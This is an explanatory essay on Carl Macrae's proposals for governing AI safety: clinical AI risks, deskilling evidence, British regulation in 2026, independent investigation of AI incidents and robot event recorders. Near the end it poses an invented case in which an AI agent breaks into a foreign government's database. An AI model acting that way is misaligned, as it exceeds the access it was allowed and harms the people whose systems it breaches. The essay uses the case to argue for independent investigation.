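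One clinician suggested continuing to audit 10% of images. This would catch frequent errors but could easily miss rare ones. If software clears 1,000 X-rays and five of them show serious disease, a random check of 100 has about a 59% chance of including none of the five.

Another worry was that hospitals would reorganise care around a product and then lose it. If software can read a scan in seconds, a clinic can give patients the result before they leave instead of several weeks later. But if the supplier closes, the hospital can't easily switch to another company's product, and the whole service may stop. Macrae calls this a "failure cascade" and pairs it with "failure isolators", such as giving the software one narrow job and auditing it regularly. Audits would help staff notice the software getting worse but would do little for a clinic whose supplier had gone bankrupt. That clinic would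 need people who could still read the scans.

Participants also saw that a hospital could use the same software to replace a radiologist and save money, or to check a radiologist's work for errors. Macrae describes the danger of the first use as a "capability constraint", in which the wish for efficiency reduces safety, and calls the second, better use a "capability intensifier". People close to patient care mostly wanted the software to check radiologists' work.

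"Learning lag" is a problem of speed. Manufacturers test hip implants for a long time before changing them, but a regulator pointed out that software could change within days, or even after every patient. Macrae's answer is "learning capacity". He argues that software should change no faster than hospitals and regulators can study it, which extends his rule for Uber's test fleet.

Embedded bias is hard to remove because past care provides both the data for training the software and the standard for judging it. If doctors used to under-treat a group of patients, software that does the same may look accurate. Under the matching principle, "embedded fairness", developers should use representative data and understand its limitations.

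Participants thought these sources of resilience desirable, but Macrae did not test whether any of them prevents harm. Some merely restate a risk as its opposite, such as "governance systems" for "governance gaps". He also chose people who were actively involved in AI, so his participants were informed but did not include ordinary nurses and doctors who have to use whatever their hospital buys.

The interviews are also older than the publication date suggests. They took place before clinicians began using large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants mostly had image-reading software in mind. One regulator said AI must have a "very, very specific function". That advice is hard to apply to a model that can summarise a consultation, suggest a diagnosis and draft a letter.

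### Which fears later evidence supports

Later research gives reasons to doubt a developer who told Macrae that the risks were minimal because nobody would use AI without supervision. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, wrong advice misled physicians even though they had AI training. Sánchez warns that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs, and one person selected the studies for the review.

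Other research also supports participants' distrust of laboratory results. When researchers independently tested a sepsis model that hospitals were already using, they found that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would assign the higher risk to the patient with sepsis only 63% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Good software doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In a randomised trial using written cases, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The scores are dated because much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but the trial supports Macrae's view that testing software on its own cannot show how well clinicians will perform when using it.

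The evidence on AI as a way of saving labour is more favourable than many of Macrae's participants expected. A Swedish trial assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported breast screening or the standard reading by two people. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which would have revealed missed cases, were no more common with AI support. It improved both efficiency and safety, at least in a well-organised programme where AI supported human readers, but the trial does not show that removing those readers would be safe.

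The evidence on deskilling conflicts, and all of it comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on a live video of the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared doctors' performance without AI before and after they began using it routinely. Sánchez reports that the share of examinations in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

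Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
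| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as similarly reassuring.

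The Norwegian result is not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, which is close to the drop that Budzyń and colleagues reported. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations after losing the AI. The trial was also too short to show what happens to people who train with AI from the start and use it for a decade, which is closer to the Air France comparison. Macrae's warning remains plausible, and hospitals have good reason to measure doctors' unassisted performance from time to time.

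### British rules in 2026

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Macrae's participants worried about the gap between approving a product and using it safely in a particular hospital, and many people still do. The MHRA set up a national commission on AI regulation in September 2025. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Because respondents chose to take part, this figure is weak evidence of general opinion.

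The commission reported on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes two gaps in the present rules. Manufacturers classify many of their own AI products as Class I, the low-risk category, so regulators have a limited understanding of the dangers. Some other products fall outside device regulation altogether. These include ambient voice tools, which listen to consultations, if their only purpose is to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. The exemption relies on the clinician's review, but the experiments on wrong AI advice give reason to doubt that safeguard.

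Many of the commission's recommendations resemble what Macrae and his participants wanted. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), new models would first operate under close supervision, like learner drivers, and receive fuller authorisation based on their results. Monitoring would continue for as long as a product was in use. The public could look up safety information about specific devices, including adverse incidents. Macrae's safety case would differ by giving patients the argument for a system's safety before the system was first used.

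HTN also reports proposals for fines, for a toolkit to help hospitals judge whether they are ready for AI, and for contracts that divide safety duties between manufacturer and hospital, so that frontline staff do not carry them all. In Clark's notice of his Cambridge appointment, Macrae also argues for a joint approach, calling for closer links between the bodies that regulate professionals, healthcare providers and products, and those that represent patients.

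The commission can only advise, and the government promised a formal response later. Even if ministers accept all its recommendations, someone in each hospital will have to do the monitoring. Jennifer Dixon, head of the commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills for it.

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), the successor to HSIB, has begun to examine ambient voice tools in hospitals. Its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, says in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that use of the technology is accelerating before people fully understand what it means for patient safety.

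## Independent investigation of AI incidents

Macrae's proposal for AI adapts one he had already made for hospitals. In a 2014 article, he and Charles Vincent, a professor at Oxford, called for an independent body to investigate serious safety failures in the NHS. It would be separate from hospitals, regulators and courts, and would try to prevent further harm without assigning blame. England created such a body, which the Health Foundation traces to their article.

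### England's healthcare investigator

The NHS had relied on one-off inquiries to learn from its worst failures, such as those at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust. According to Medical Xpress' *Independent safety investigation needed in the NHS* (2014), Macrae and Vincent objected that each inquiry had to work out its own methods and dissolved once it had reported, so it couldn't check whether anyone followed its recommendations. Aviation, shipping and the railways each had a permanent investigator. Macrae and Vincent wanted a small agency for healthcare that could start work within hours and monitor its recommendations for years if necessary.

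A parliamentary committee took up the idea, with Macrae as an adviser, and HSIB opened in April 2017. At first it belonged to NHS Improvement, a regulator whose own decisions it might need to examine. Shortly before HSIB opened, Medical Xpress (2017) reported Macrae and Vincent's argument that Parliament should make it fully independent by law. The HSIB Expert Advisory Group, which included Macrae, recommended the same in its *Report of the Expert Advisory Group*. Parliament did this in the Health and Care Act 2022, and HSSIB replaced HSIB in October 2023.

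The most disputed part of the plan was the "safe space", which stops investigators from passing on what witnesses tell them to the police or regulators. Macrae (2018), in *Healthcare safety investigations must offer a safe space for learning*, argued that people will otherwise withhold information. Only 45% of NHS staff thought their organisation treated people fairly after an incident. He also cited the collapse in pilots' reports after the American aviation regulator withdrew, in 1972, its promise not to prosecute pilots who reported certain events.

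Patients and families feared that the safe space would hide the truth from them or weaken their legal claims. Macrae answered that they would lose nothing they already had. Hospitals would still owe them an explanation, courts and regulators could still gather their own evidence, and the investigator would publish all the relevant facts. But an injured patient may be unable to use the most revealing interview in court. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* objects that this sacrifice rests on the untested assumption that protected investigations make care safer for everyone. The pilots' case shows that protection can increase reporting, but not that it makes care safer.

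In *Investigating for improvement?*, Macrae (2019) accepted that the approach was "relatively new and untested" in healthcare and called for independent evaluation of its recommendations. He helped design HSIB and then worked there, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

HSSIB nearly lost its independence in 2026. A government review had recommended moving its work into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator Macrae had advised, and ministers included the plan in their Health Bill. Patient safety managers feared conflicts of interest and thought staff would speak less openly to a body that also inspected hospitals. Macrae raised similar concerns, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). The Commission itself warned that the transfer could undermine patient safety, as Titcombe reported in a newsletter for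 the Health Service Journal. The government dropped the plan in October. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet now lists keeping HSSIB's current status as one of the Bill's proposals.

### Blade Runners and tin kickers

*From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) applies the argument to AI. Macrae uses the two jobs in the title to contrast two ways of governing AI safety. In the film *Blade Runner*, agents hunt down and destroy humanoid machines that have gone rogue. "Tin kickers" are air crash investigators, who pick through wreckage. The Uber crash illustrates the differences.

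An AI incident can be investigated in the manner of a "Blade Runner", the film character who hunts down rogue androids, by finding a single culprit and removing it, or in the manner of a "tin kicker", slang for an air crash investigator, by examining the whole system from the technology to its regulators. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors indicted only the car's operator, but federal investigators also examined the software, the company and the state's oversight.

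The second contrast is between punishment and learning. Macrae still wants people to be accountable, but for improving safety in future. After the crash, an executive would have to show what the company had changed, and someone else would decide whether anyone deserved punishment.

A Blade Runner asks whether someone broke a rule, and Uber's operator clearly did if she was watching television on her phone. A tin kicker wants to know how people actually do the job and why breaking the rule might have seemed reasonable to them. Other Uber operators had broken the phone rule too, which suggests that something was wrong with the job as well as with the people doing it.

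Finally, unlike Blade Runners, who work in secret, tin kickers involve everyone with a stake in the accident, though they keep the final say over the findings. The safe space keeps the raw interviews confidential, which limits this openness in a way the essay does not discuss.

The comparison is too favorable to accident investigators, who should be compared with courts and regulators. Courts and regulators often work in public and can force a company to act, while investigators can only make recommendations. Macrae reports that Tesla did not acknowledge the recommendations that federal investigators made after a fatal crash in 2016. Uber did respond to its own crash, but gave itself up to five years to build a safety management system.

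Macrae's proposal, from his work on healthcare, is to use publicity to get recommendations acted on. Investigators would keep a public record of every recommendation and what its recipient did about it, and would publish lists of the most urgent unsolved problems. Airline safety offices used similar pressure, but on managers who answered to the same board as they did. A carmaker that doesn't mind the embarrassment can ignore a public list. Macrae wants regulation alongside investigation, but he doesn't say when a regulator should make an ignored recommendation mandatory.

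### One missed cancer and the seven components

In his paper on the Uber crash, Macrae lists seven components of a system for learning from AI failures. They are broad, so an example helps. Suppose X-ray software of the kind that worried his interviewees clears a woman's chest X-ray without a radiologist seeing it, and six months later she returns with a tumour that is plainly visible on the original image.

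System transparency lets people see what software did and how a hospital was using it. Macrae extends the idea from algorithms to organisations. For example, an investigator would need to know which diseases the software could detect and who decided that no radiologist would look at the images it cleared. An investigator who didn't know who made that decision might blame the algorithm for a choice that managers made to save money.

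An **event recorder**, like an aircraft's "black box", would preserve the evidence by storing the image, the software's score, the threshold for calling the image normal and the software version in use that day. Without these records, investigators may be unable to reproduce the error if the supplier has since updated the software. Macrae also wants routine monitoring, and reports of near misses from staff and the public, to capture the small failures that precede disasters.

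Investigators need access to data held by both the hospital and the supplier. The hospital has the patient's notes, while the supplier has the design documents and knows about complaints from other hospitals. The supplier may refuse to share its records because they contain trade secrets. BCS, the British professional body for computing, points out that aircraft manufacturers also compete, yet accept that investigators may examine their products and publish what caused an accident. Macrae proposes technical standards for sharing data and a legal guarantee that nobody will use shared safety data for punishment.

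That guarantee addresses a company's fear of being sued, but not its fear that a rival will copy its product. Investigators could read confidential material and publish only their conclusions, but Macrae does not say what a company could keep out of a report. His guarantee also creates a problem for a patient who wants to bring a claim. A doctor who has spoken to investigators can still give evidence in court, but the software's log may be the only record of what it did, and Macrae does not explain how the patient could obtain it. A sensible rule would protect interviews with investigators and leave the original log available to courts.

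Risk professionals know what to do with the evidence and have the authority to act on it. Macrae wants them to be able to pause operations and challenge design decisions, and to understand psychology and organisations as well as engineering. In this case, they could make radiologists check every image again while the inquiry continued, rather than let the software go on clearing X-rays.

Systemic investigation can be local or national. The hospital's own team might discover that nobody was auditing the cleared images. A national investigator could also find that 40 other hospitals used the same software in the same way, or that the regulator had approved it assuming a radiologist would see every image. Macrae wants both kinds of investigation to be independent of commercial pressure and separate from any process that assigns blame.

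The missed tumour gives investigators a patient and an image to start from, but a biased system may not. Suppose the software misses 10% of cancers in the majority group and 20% in a minority group, and each hospital sees 40 cancers a year in the majority and 10 in the minority.

| Invented case | Cancers in majority | Missed | Cancers in minority | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 40 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
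| 100 hospitals | 4,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 200 |

Staff at one hospital would see two missed cancers in the minority group and four in the majority, and might notice nothing odd. Across 100 hospitals, the minority group's higher error rate causes 100 extra missed cancers a year. Unlike crashes, these errors leave no wreckage, and someone has to pool the hospitals' data before anyone knows there is something to investigate.

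Macrae wrote that similar failures in healthcare can harm different patients in different places, and that national investigators should look for the common cause. They can therefore investigate a recurring risk as well as a single accident. His proposals for routine monitoring and data sharing would also help identify such risks, provided that someone compared error rates between groups. But he does not say who should make these comparisons or how large a difference should trigger an investigation.

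**Safety governance** turns investigators' findings into changes. Without it, the software could remain unchanged even after an excellent report. Governance includes a safety management system inside each organisation, regulation outside it, and a precise definition of the outcomes to avoid. For example, a hospital might define the software clearing an X-ray with visible cancer as an event that always requires a review.

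Learning cultures determine how much investigators hear. A radiographer may have seen the software clear several strange-looking images and said nothing because the last person who complained got into trouble. Macrae wants a just culture and staff who are able to act quickly on urgent problems.

The seven components depend on one another, so a company that adopted only the cheapest ones would gain much less than a seventh of the full benefit from each. For example, a black box is of little use if nobody is allowed to examine its data. Macrae doesn't give costs or an order of priority, or say who should fund an AI investigator or which incidents are serious enough to need one.

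### Testing a black box for robots

Macrae has also worked with Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, on how to investigate accidents involving robots that work among people. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), which Macrae co-wrote, proposes giving every such robot an event recorder, called an "ethical black box", that would continuously save the most recent data and overwrite the oldest. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds.

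For Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, the recorder would store samples from its cameras and microphones, the commands sent to its motors, the positions of its joints, and anything it said or displayed. It would also log the robot's battery level, internet connection, location and the main decisions of its AI. This would give investigators a lot of evidence, but the recorder would also store pictures and sound from inside people's homes.

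Winfield and Macrae's team illustrate the method with a fictional case. Rose, an elderly woman, falls while reaching for a high cupboard, and her care robot fails to call for help. The investigators interview Rose, her neighbour, a paramedic and the cleaner, and read the robot's log. They then draw a diagram of causes and test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one.

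The team concludes that the robot did not cause the fall. It failed to raise the alarm because it had lost its connection to the hub that ran the smart home, and because repeated disinfecting, which the retirement complex required, had almost certainly damaged its sensors. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it would not have helped because it also relied on the hub. The robot had asked aloud for help with its connection, probably to someone who did not understand the problem. The team recommends a backup connection through the mobile phone network and alerts that go to an engineer instead of Rose.

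The case illustrates a sociotechnical failure well, because an engineer who looked only at the robot might never have asked about the cleaning. But the researchers invented the accident and all the evidence, so it was bound to be solvable.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later trial with a real machine and real investigators, in which volunteers acted out an accident in February 2024. Macrae was not an author of this paper. One volunteer, playing a warehouse worker called Paul, wore a powered frame that helped him lift boxes. In the story, Paul had a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then went back to work alone, and a box fell on his face when the frame lost power. The organisers had planned the power cut, but the two volunteer investigators did not know about it.

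The recorder saved 12 values every second. Six concerned the electrical activity of Paul's arm muscles and the frame's response to it, and the other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. All 12 fell to zero at the time of Paul's accident, which convinced the investigators that the power had failed. They recommended a design that would not freeze under load.

The investigators had less success with the scuffle. Mike said that Paul had used the frame's strength to push him, and Paul denied it. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which supported Paul. However, a fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing muscle sensor data relevant to the dispute, so the investigators could not be confident.

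The trial shows that people can use such a log alongside interviews to find a hidden cause. It was a single run with no comparison group without the log, so it can't show how much the log helped. It also left out most of what makes real investigations difficult. The manufacturer's staff helped run the exercise, and nobody faced a lawsuit or had a trade secret to protect.

### Reporting, audit and investigation in 2026

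Companies and governments now have several ways of dealing with AI incidents. Most involve reporting or audit, which people easily confuse with independent investigation.

| Activity | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Someone discloses that an incident occurred | Usually the company |
| Audit | Someone checks the company's controls against a standard | An outside firm, often paid by the company |
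| Independent investigation | Someone works out why an incident occurred and recommends changes | A body separate from the company, its regulator and the courts |

Macrae's paper appeared before the EU AI Act became law, so the comparison with his proposals is not his own.

The EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI to report serious incidents to national authorities. They usually have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company must then investigate the incident itself. The Act doesn't require reports of near misses, although the airline investigators Macrae studied learned mostly from them. Medical devices have their own reporting rules, so the Act requires additional reports only for breaches of fundamental rights. That might cover a biased diagnostic system once someone had noticed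 the bias.

Most of this will also not take effect for some time. The EU's Digital Omnibus package delays the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A developer can also publish its own accounts of what went wrong. Other developers can learn from these accounts, which resemble the open collection of safety problems that Macrae admires in aviation. But the developer chooses what to publish and writes the explanations. Outsiders also can't tell how many incidents occurred in total. The same problem makes hospitals' report counts hard to interpret.

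Independent investigation also depends heavily on prompt disclosure. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign government's database and its developer tells nobody for three months, it helps little that an investigator could have started within hours.

An outside auditor might find that the developer had no reliable way to warn a foreign government about a breach. The developer's own safety staff could act as the risk professionals Macrae wants, but only if they had the authority to stop work.

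Even a good audit would leave much of this invented case unexplained. An independent investigator would want the agent's logs and interviews with staff at both the developer and the government agency, to find out why the agent accessed the database, why the database's defences failed and why the government took so long to find out. With only reporting and audits, no body separate from the company and its regulator would be responsible for answering these questions.
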